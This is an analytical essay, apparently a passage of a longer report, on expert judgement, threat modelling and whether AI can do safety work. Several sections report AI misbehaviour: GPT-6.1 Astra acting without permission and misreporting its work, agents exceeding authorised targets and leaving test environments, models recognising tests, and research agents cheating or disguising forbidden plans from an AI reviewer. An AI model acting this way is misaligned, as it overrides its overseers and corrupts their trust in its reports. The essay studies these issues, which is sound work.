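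OpenAI said the launch was "the wrong call" and now treats hallucination, deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to stop a launch. It has committed to blocking a launch on qualitative signals even when the A/B results look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. Three months later, a Georgetown Law team that included former chief technologists of American regulators pointed out that OpenAI had published only summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

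### How much the hunch was worth

The episode only partly supports trusting the testers over the numbers, because the testers had not identified the fault. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and a manager who hears only that a model feels off has nothing specific to check or fix.

One case also does not show how often such hunches are wrong. Lambert says that odd-seeming models are common and that it is very hard to work out what is odd about them. Suppose 5 per cent of updates have a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 90 per cent of the faulty updates and 30 per cent of the sound ones. An update that makes them uneasy then has about a 14 per cent chance of having a serious fault (0.045 ÷ 0.33). A company that blocked every such update would hold back about six sound ones for each faulty one. If testers felt uneasy about only 5 per cent of the sound updates,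 the chance would be about 49 per cent, and blocking would be much easier to justify.

OpenAI's account doesn't include the figures needed to choose between these cases. The company had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, too few to estimate a false alarm rate. But a hunch with only a 14 per cent chance of being right can still be worth acting on if doing so takes little effort. With around 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, OpenAI could reasonably have spent a few more days asking the testers which conversations had bothered them.

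### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI made the opposite choice about GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, and the other press accounts draw on its interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model pushed ahead without permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave users inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* says the Journal did not identify.

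Tests evidently played a large part in this decision, and people chose what to test. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built a test of whether a model with a very hard or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without the safeguards used in its public version, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes tests of whether a model respects warnings and whether it deceives users when its search tool is broken.

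The scores still needed interpreting. Mint reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra *more* likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulation, so two tests of much the same fault ranked the models in opposite orders. The tests probably put the models in different situations, and someone has to decide which situation is closer to real use.

Two of OpenAI's goals also conflicted. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to "laziness", OpenAI's term for giving up before a task is finished. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that Jain told the Journal it is difficult to get a model to push through obstacles and also stay within its permitted scope. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that anything to do with safety involves a "trade-off"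 and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". These remarks leave it unclear whether the model missed a fixed limit or OpenAI made a judgement, and the press accounts give no scores or cut-offs that would settle it.

Both decisions are consistent with OpenAI following its measurements. It launched in April 2025, when the measurements were good, and didn't launch in September 2026, when at least some of them were bad. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI would now stop a launch because of testers' doubts alone.

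OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes the company's finding that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of inaccurate reporting. The problem may be much milder in GPT-6.2 than in GPT-6.1, but outsiders would need comparable scores for the two models to know whether OpenAI held them to the same standard.

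### When experience makes people accurate

Psychologists have studied for decades when to trust experienced people's judgement. Gary Klein admired experts and studied them at work, while Daniel Kahneman ran experiments that showed how badly intuition can fail. They spent several years looking for the source of their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they conclude that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to provide reliable cues to what will happen, and long practice with quick, clear feedback to learn those cues.

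Experience can make expert judgement reliable. Some nurses in intensive care units for newborn babies could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Klein found that fire commanders usually considered a single plan, imagined carrying it out, and changed it only if they foresaw a problem. This works because they have seen many fires and found out each time whether they were right.

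Early in his career, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, a job that lacked reliable cues. He felt sure he could tell who would do well, and he stayed confident in each new assessment even after reports from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing. He and Klein therefore warn against taking an expert's confidence as evidence that she is right.

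The same person can be an expert at one task and not at another, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. For example, auditors may be good at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A review Kahneman and Klein cite found skill in test pilots, livestock judges and insurance analysts, and poor performance in stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. According to Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making*, it is now widely accepted that expertise depends on conditions of this kind.

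*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, combined 136 studies in which a professional and a fixed rule each predicted something about people's health or behaviour. The rules were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. By Kahneman and Klein's count, the rules were better in 63 studies, the professionals were better in 8, and there was no real difference in 65.

Much of the rules' advantage comes from consistency, because people often give different answers when they see the same case twice. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He built a formula for each clinician that copied the weight that clinician gave each score. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

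These results favour formalising only part of the work. Kuncel (2013) summarises earlier reviews as finding that people are good at gathering information but less good at combining it into a decision. In these studies, somebody also had to work out which test scores to collect before a formula could combine them, a job more like threat modelling than like ranking a finished list of threats.

Kahneman and Klein point out that a formula also needs a measurable outcome, a body of similar past cases, and conditions stable enough that it won't soon become obsolete. Bank lending meets all three requirements, and they report that formulas have made loan decisions fairer, faster and cheaper. All three are missing when a frontier company has to decide whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon.

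### Does AI safety give experts useful feedback?

"AI safety expert" covers several jobs, and the feedback in them differs a great deal.

| Task | When the expert finds out whether she was right |
|---|---|
| Finding a request that gets past a filter | Within seconds |
| Judging whether users will be worse off with an update | Days or weeks after launch, if somebody looks |
| Listing the threats to a product such as the email assistant | Months or years later, and only for threats that attackers use and someone detects |
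| Judging whether a model could cause a catastrophe | Probably never |

People who attack filters for a living should meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions for developing real skill. The GPT-4o testers could have developed some too, since each launch gave them some feedback on their earlier impressions. But a company with people doing all four jobs may assume that someone excellent at the first is also good at the last.

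Catastrophes are too rare for experts to correct their estimates of the risk from experience. Suppose one expert thinks each new frontier model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and another thinks the chance is 0.1 per cent. Ten releases without a catastrophe would have a probability of about 90 per cent on the first estimate and 99 per cent on the second, so they would favour the second by only about 1.1 to 1. It would take about 330 such releases to favour it by 20 to 1, and by then the models would be very different from the first ones.

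Smaller incidents help to some extent. OpenAI learned from the attack on Hugging Face that its agents could leave a test environment, and it created a new evaluation in response. But people can learn about large accidents from small ones only if the two have similar causes.

Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who was good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his predictions by feeling patients' tongues and didn't wash his hands, so he was giving them the disease. In AI safety, a warning can instead prevent the harm it predicts. If an expert warns that a model is dangerous, the company adds safeguards and nothing happens, she can't tell whether the safeguards worked or the danger was never there.

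Models that can tell they are being tested make this worse. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra, as thezvi reports from OpenAI's system card. An expert who has watched a hundred models behave well in tests may have learnt little about how they behave outside them. Experience with older models also becomes less useful as new ones arrive. For example, having learnt to recognise trouble in chatbots helps a tester less when the next model works on its own for hours.

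### How well people find threats

Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024) point out in *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* that few researchers have studied how organisations carry out threat modelling in practice. Even fewer have measured whether people find the right threats.

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, was the first to measure how fast and accurate people were with STRIDE, the six-category method described earlier. The participants were 57 final-year master's students in computer science, who took part over three years of a university course. They worked in small teams, without software tools, on a system that newspapers could use to publish digital editions, and had about 50 pages of documentation. In the third year, the researchers used a version of the system that already had controls over who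 could log in and what they could do, to see whether the results held for a more developed design.

The researchers asked how many valid threats the students found per hour, how many of the listed threats were wrong, and how many real ones the students missed. The second and third measures are usually called precision and recall:

```
precision = real threats on the list / all threats on the list
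recall    = real threats on the list / all real threats
```

Suppose the email assistant faces 50 real threats, and a team lists 25, of which 20 are real. The list's precision is 80 per cent and its recall is 40 per cent. A manager who goes through the list would be impressed that four out of five entries are right, but she could not tell from it that the team had missed 30 threats.

Scandariato and colleagues found that STRIDE was fairly easy to learn and use but took a lot of time, and that students missed many threats. These omissions were the students' main weakness, and a reader of their lists couldn't have seen them. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* warns against comparing these results directly with those of later experiments, because the conditions differed.

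The study used students, so it can't show how much experience would have helped. Like every study of recall, it also needs someone to list all the real threats. If experts write that list, a threat they all overlook doesn't count as missed, and the study overstates recall.

The method seemed to matter even among the experienced automotive specialists whom Tuma and colleagues observed. The team that began with the most important assets found more of the high-priority threats and wrote more detailed attack scenarios, but the researchers found no difference in the two teams' productivity.

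The closest comparison of experts with novices is on a related task, rating the severity of software vulnerabilities. In *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments*, Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues (2018) asked 73 people to rate 30 vulnerabilities using a standard scoring system, based on factors such as whether an attacker can strike over a network and whether a user has to do something first. The participants were 35 computer science students with no security training, 19 students with three or four years of it, and 19 security professionals, whose median experience was six years among those who gave details. Each person had 90 minutes to rate the vulnerabilities from short written descriptions. The researchers compared these ratings with the official ones from the group that maintains the scoring system.

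People with a background in security did better than those without one, but the professionals had no clear advantage over the security students. Individual differences mattered more than years of experience or formal education. Allodi and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people with more years in security found fewer vulnerabilities in code.

The test probably understates what experience adds. Participants had three minutes per vulnerability, and none had used this version of the scoring system. They could not look at a real system or question the people who built it, which is much of what experienced threat modellers do. The professionals had also signed up for a training course on the scoring system, so they may not be typical.

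Even so, the study counts against picking experts by length of service. If ability varies more between individuals than between the categories on their CVs, a company would do better to test candidates on a system with known flaws.

### Methods that discipline judgement

Kahneman and Klein both recommend the premortem, a method Klein devised. A team describes its plan, then imagines that the plan has gone ahead and been a disaster. Everyone takes two minutes to write down why, and the facilitator goes round the table collecting reasons, starting with the leader. The method is meant to keep doubts from disappearing as an organisation commits to a plan. In an experiment, people produced more criticisms when told that an outcome was certain. This is evidence that the method draws out more objections, but not that it leads to better decisions.

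A premortem might have helped with the GPT-4o update. If the meeting had begun with "It is next week and we have had to withdraw this update. Why?", testers who only felt that something was off would have had to suggest a reason, and one of them might have said that the model was flattering users.

Researchers can also help experts put their knowledge into words. When the nurses couldn't explain how they recognised infections, researchers interviewed them about particular babies and identified the signs they had noticed. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, and a training programme based on them spread widely. An AI company could likewise interview testers about particular conversations and turn the answers into automated tests. That would formalise part of the testers'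 judgement, but only after they had exercised it.

Another way is to score the experts. In structured expert elicitation, the organisers ask for numerical estimates, include some questions whose answers the organisers already know or soon will, and give more weight to the experts who do well on those. For example, suppose the email company asks two analysts for ranges that they are 90 per cent sure contain the right answer, on 20 questions such as how many planted forgeries the reviewers will miss next month. A well-calibrated analyst should be right on about 18. If one is right on 17 and the other on 9, the second is clearly too sure of herself, because a well-calibrated analyst would get 9 or fewer right less than once in a million attempts. The score must also reward narrow ranges, or an analyst could do well by making nearly all her ranges wide enough to include every possible answer.

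OpenAI could easily measure how well its testers predict problems. Before each launch, and before seeing any test results, each tester would write down the chance that the company will have to withdraw the model within a month. After enough launches, the company would know whose doubts to take seriously. If a tester's doubts stopped a launch, nobody would learn whether they were justified, but an early trial with volunteers could provide some evidence.

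Scoring people's forecasts has been a very good way to find out whom not to rely on. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts of political and economic events from highly educated experts and waited about 15 years to see what happened. Their long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Without a record, the experts could have gone on believing in their skill, as Kahneman did when he assessed officer candidates.

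But experts who score well on questions with known answers may not do as well on the questions that matter most. Weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature and rain than hail. An analyst who accurately predicts how many attacks will get past a filter next month may have no special insight into whether a future model will deceive its developers.

A company can also have two teams list threats independently and use the overlap to estimate how many threats both missed, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some and counting how many of those turn up in a second catch. If one team finds *a* real threats, another finds *b*, and *m* are on both lists, the total is roughly *ab* ÷ *m*. Suppose the teams find 20 and 15 threats to the email assistant, with 6 in common. The estimated total is 50, and the two lists together contain 29, so both teams missed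 about 21. The estimate is too low if the teams tend to find the same obvious threats and miss the same obscure ones, which is likely when they trained together or start from the same diagram.

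## Can AI systems do the threat modelling and choose the mitigations?

A company could get a list of threats from a language model within minutes and compare it with its engineers' list. If the model's list were as good as an expert's, finding threats would still take judgement, but software would supply that judgement and the company would need far fewer experts.

People who say that AI can do threat modelling may mean that it can propose threats, rank them for a particular organisation, or be accountable for deciding what to do about them. Researchers have tested several models on proposing threats but have hardly tested them on ranking. Accountability depends partly on law and custom, so no test of a model could settle whether AI can be accountable.

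### Proposing threats

In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) tested eight models on threats to 5G mobile networks. They asked each model which of the six STRIDE categories applied to each of six threats from an earlier catalogue. That makes 36 yes-or-no decisions, and the catalogue's answer is yes for 14 of them. They tested 52 configurations by varying the prompt and the randomness of the models' answers.

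They scored the answers by F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high:

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

They also marked models down for unusable answers, such as an empty reply or an invented category. The best configuration found 11 of the 14 correct labels and added 7 wrong ones, so its precision was 61 per cent, its recall 79 per cent and its F1 about 69 per cent. A program that answered yes every time would have a recall of 100 per cent, a precision of 39 per cent (14 ÷ 36) and an F1 of 56 per cent, and only 8 of the 52 configurations had a higher F1 than that.

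Pourhanifeh and colleagues conclude that nobody should trust these models to do threat modelling on their own, which is surely right. But they tested small models from Meta's 2024 Llama 3 family. Some had extra training on security or telecommunications texts, which didn't reliably help. A company choosing a model today would pick a much larger and newer one. The task was also narrower than real threat modelling, because the models only sorted threats that somebody had already found.

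Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, gave a newer model a more realistic task. They used two applications built with deliberate flaws so that people can practise security testing, a cloud service with 7 known flaws and a mock bank with 63. The lists of flaws served as an answer key. The researchers gave diagrams and descriptions of the applications, but not the lists of flaws, to ThreMoLIA, a tool they had built on OpenAI's GPT-5 model from August 2025, and to Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which applies a fixed library of threats to a diagram. For each flaw, an expert then decided whether any threat on a tool's list described it or the condition that made it possible.

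ThreMoLIA covered 65 of the 70 flaws and Microsoft's tool covered 39. ThreMoLIA covered all ten flaws in the mock bank's AI customer-service assistant, and Microsoft's tool covered none of them.

This is good evidence that a language model knows the common mistakes in web applications, including AI ones, but weaker evidence that a company could rely on the list. Adamov and colleagues didn't count irrelevant threats, so a tool could score well by producing a very long list. The figure of 65 also combines two runs on the bank with extra documentation. When the model had only the diagrams and descriptions, it covered 53 flaws. Both applications are public, so GPT-5 may have been trained on them. The researchers renamed them to reduce this risk, but a model might still recognise a design. The people who planted the flaws also chose ones they already knew about.

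The results also test the method of estimating missed threats from the overlap between two lists. In two runs on the bank, ThreMoLIA covered 54 and 52 of the 63 flaws, and 58 between them, so 48 were found in both runs. The method therefore estimates a total of 54 × 52 ÷ 48, or about 58.5 flaws. A company relying on this estimate would think it had found almost every flaw when it had missed five. Because two runs of one model tend to miss the same flaws, a second run is a poor substitute for a second team.

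AI has done worse in comparisons with human experts. Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*, compared 56 threat models from six AI tools with lists by novices and experts for two systems involving biometric login. The tools' threats somewhat resembled the human ones, but the tools performed poorly overall, especially at finding the threats that experts found. Prompt wording explained about as much of the difference between tools as the models' reasoning ability did. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* describes a test of OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet on 24 systems with 745 known threats. The models quickly produced plausible threats, including some missing from the answer key, but lacked an expert's depth and reliability.

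Both tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do much better. The tests also depend on lists written by human experts, and Adamov and colleagues point out that these may leave out threats that matter. A model that proposes a good threat missing from the list gets no credit unless somebody assesses the threat itself.

The best evidence on more recent models comes from the related task of finding flaws in code. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, tested three models on real flaws at their employer, Airbnb. Outside hackers, hired testers or the company's own engineers had reported the flaws, and the company had fixed them. GPT-5.5 did best when the models read the change that had introduced a flaw, finding 57 per cent of 40 flaws (95 per cent confidence interval 42 to 72). Sonnet 4.6 did best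 when they searched the code as it stood just before the fix, finding 69 per cent of 49 flaws (56 to 81). Even the best model in each test therefore missed three or four in ten of the flaws that people had already found. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri argue that public tests can't predict such results, because many of a company's flaws come from its own software and its own rules about who may see what.

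### Ranking threats for one organisation

If a model proposes 60 sensible threats, the company still has to decide which five to deal with. In *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti want a description to identify the design flaw, propose a remedy, argue why the threat matters and fit the system at hand. The last two depend on the organisation as well as the system diagram.

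There is hardly any evidence on whether AI can do this. *LLMs in DevSecOps* (2026), a review from November, covers 21 studies of language models in secure software development. Only three deal with threat modelling and security planning, and those cover only a few kinds of system. None of the tests described above involved a model ranking threats for a particular company.

Such a test would be easy to run. A researcher could give a model the diagram of the email assistant three times, describing the company first as the furniture seller, then as the clinic and then as the card-only shop, and check whether the ranking changed as it should. A current model would probably manage this if the descriptions said how customers pay and what the records contain. Without those details the task would be harder, because the model would have to notice the gap and ask. Some of what an analyst needs isn't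 written down and can only be learned by talking to the managers.

A company could instead rank threats by formula and let a model fill in the numbers. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) analyses a protocol for payments that AI agents make on people's behalf, and its researchers scored 48 threats this way:

```
score = (severity + agent factor) ÷ 2 × 0.97
```

Severity comes from a standard scoring system for software vulnerabilities and runs from 0 to 10. The agent factor is the sum of ten properties, such as autonomy and use of memory, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The 0.97 lowers the score slightly because the attacks had been demonstrated but not yet seen in real use.

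One threat, in which an attacker plants text that shapes a payment order before the user signs it, has a severity of 8.3 and an agent factor of 6.5. It therefore scores 7.2, just above the 7.0 threshold for "high". If the researchers had scored one of the ten properties half a point lower, the threat would have scored 6.9, which is "medium". The arithmetic is mechanical, but somebody has to decide whether a property is "partially present", and that decision can determine whether a company acts. The scores also reflect how a company has set up its agents, but not what it stands to lose.

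### Choosing mitigations

*ThreatForest* (2026), which presents a system that drafts attack scenarios and remedies, notes that earlier work on AI threat modelling stopped at identifying threats. The best evidence that AI can find good mitigations comes instead from research on making models behave well.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known failures to reduce in small open models. The failures were sycophancy, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to comply with harmful requests), prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) and concealing uncertainty. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent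 would read the research, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour and get a score. It could then see what the others had tried and propose a better method.

The score measures how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect one a method closes on each test:

```
fraction closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)
```

A model that gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time before training and 80 per cent afterwards has closed half the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions over three to five tests. If a method closes 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 of the gap on three tests, its overall score is about 0.27 (the cube root of 0.02). A method that closes none of the gap on one test scores zero, so an agent can't win by fixing one test and ignoring the rest. A separate check disqualified methods that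 made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

The agents improved the models on all ten failures, including on a test they had never seen. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each developing a method. They collected 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. The computing for one agent cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers were paid $150.

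Chen and colleagues rightly don't treat this as a direct comparison. The agents could try a method, see the score and revise it, but the human researchers submitted an idea without testing it. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. If 150 equally good methods each got a score with a typical random error of two points, the highest score would be about five points too high. Researchers at leading companies, with more time and more at stake, might also have had better ideas.

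The result is still impressive, because new agents given a human idea to start from did no better than those that chose their own direction. The agents didn't need much originality either. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods were versions of one published approach, which they kept improving.

But people had already made the choices that correspond to threat modelling. They picked the ten failures, chose or built the tests, and decided which abilities a fix must not damage. An agent working on sycophancy needs a test for it, and OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or too rare to have a test. The agents could also change only how a model was trained. They could make it less likely to obey instructions hidden in an email, but they couldn't have suggested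 that the email assistant doesn't need access to customer records.

Agents did much worse when they had no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents running on Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished research papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. One was about controlling a language model's personality traits, and the other about detecting when new data no longer resemble the data a model was built for. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

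The agents did all the engineering. They fixed broken servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. But the graders gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents had started with sensible ideas, tested them on small or artificial data, given up too soon and written papers about why nothing worked. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software failed in much the same way.

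Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew they were reading an AI's work, and they had already answered the same question in their own way. Some of the project's leaders also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. However, the graders complained about basic faults, such as conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence.

Kirgis and colleagues also come closest to testing whether AI systems can rank problems by importance. The agents had AI reviewers comment on their drafts, and the reviewers raised many of the faults that human experts later found. But the reviewers listed the fatal faults among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all alike, adding caveats and keeping the same approach. A threat model can fail in the same way if it lists the one threat that matters among dozens of others.

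The two studies are compatible, because agents did well when someone had built a reliable measure of success and poorly when they had to judge for themselves what counted as success. Threat modelling mostly requires that kind of judgement. Choosing a mitigation can rely on a measure instead, once somebody has decided what to protect and how to measure the protection.

### Telling a good threat model from a plausible one

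Suppose a model gives the furniture company a clearly written list of 60 threats and a recommended safeguard. An experienced analyst could look for what is missing, but an inexperienced one might be satisfied too easily, as Shostack's student was with the AI-drawn diagram that had no trust boundaries. The company would therefore need an expert to judge whether it could rely on the model's analysis alone.

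In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute explain why this could get worse. They distinguish crisp tasks, where experts agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria. People can easily supervise some fuzzy tasks, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. On others, their judgement is systematically wrong, and an AI trained on their approval will learn to make the mistakes they don't notice. An AI may also make mistakes that no person would, so reviewers don't think to look for them.

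Their other worry is about combining evidence. Suppose a company asks five AI reviewers to look for a flaw, and each has a 20 per cent chance of missing it. If their errors are independent, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 times (0.2^5). If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all five will miss it 20 per cent of the time. Five clean reports would look the same to the company in either case. Human experts who trained together have this problem too, but copies of one model are probably more alike than any five people.

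Bowkis and colleagues discuss research meant to show that a future AI is not secretly pursuing its own goals, where an undetected error could be catastrophic. The furniture company is in a better position, because customer complaints will eventually reveal some of the threats it missed, and it can add them to its list.

An AI judge is an automated check that software can run on every threat model, but nobody can derive its verdict from a rule, as they can when checking a recipient against the address on file. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri's test uses both kinds of check. They confirm that a case is sound by requiring the flaw to be present just before the fix and absent just after it. They use another AI to judge whether a model's report would have led engineers to the flaw. They call this judge "not a neutral oracle" and say that its accuracy limits how much any of their figures can mean.

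An AI judge is therefore better understood as a source of cheap, repeatable judgements, and a company has to measure how good they are. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiments, the AI reviewers that the agents set up never accepted a draft, which agreed with the human experts. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would also have been right. Telling a good reviewer from one that rejects everything takes a set of papers already known to be good or bad. The agents also gave too much weight to an outside AI reviewer that recommended accepting early drafts. A company whose AI judges disagree will have to decide which to believe.

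Agents may also try to mislead a judge. Chen and colleagues checked all 1,601 of their agents' methods for cheating and confirmed it in 39 (2.4 per cent). Most of these agents resubmitted the same model in the hope of a lucky score, but eight tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI that reviewed it. None of the cheating methods was among the reported results. These figures include only the cheating that another AI noticed, and the researchers say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

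A company can test an AI analyst on systems with known flaws, just as it can test a human analyst. The AI is easier to test because it can analyse a thousand systems in a day. But the results apply to one version of the model with one set of instructions, and the company may replace that version within months. They would also be weak evidence of how well the AI finds threats that nobody has put into a test.

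### Answering for the decision

To answer for a decision, someone has to give reasons for it, have the authority to decide otherwise, and bear some of the consequences if it turns out badly. A language model can write out reasons, often more fully than a busy engineer would, though these may not be what produced its answer. A company could also give it the authority to act. But it can't pay a fine, lose its job or compensate a patient. The penalties in California's law fall on the developer, however much of the safety work its models do. However well a model scores on threat modelling, if the clinic follows its advice and leaks a diagnosis, the clinic has to answer for the leak.

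Requiring a person to approve everything an AI decides doesn't help much if she can't tell whether its advice is good, because she is then like the tired reviewer who approves every email. She can take real responsibility for a decision if she understands the reasons well enough to reject them, or if she knows how often the model has been right in similar cases. Doctors act on laboratory tests that they couldn't carry out themselves, and patients accept this because somebody has measured the error rates. The email company could build a record of its model's accuracy within a year or two, but nobody could build one for a model's judgement that the next model won't cause a catastrophe.

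The clinic could reasonably let a model add threats to its list without asking anyone, because a bad suggestion takes only a few minutes to read. It could also let the model calculate what each safeguard would cost. But the choice of safeguard depended on whether the clinic counted a leaked record as a loss of £50,000 or £1,000. A model could identify this, and might well recommend the higher figure. Even so, a patient who thinks the clinic undervalued her privacy should be able to complain to a person who chose the figure and can change it.

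Frontier companies have a further difficulty, because the model advising them may be one of their own. In an early trial, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 correct the ten failures in an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, Sonnet had raised that version's score on an automated audit to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the model Anthropic released. If such work becomes routine, a company's models will help both to make their successors safe and to produce the evidence of their safety. Bowkis and colleagues expect people to assemble the overall safety assessment at first, and agents to do more of it later, in forms that readers find increasingly unfamiliar. The person who signs the assessment would be legally responsible for it, even if they could not follow its argument.
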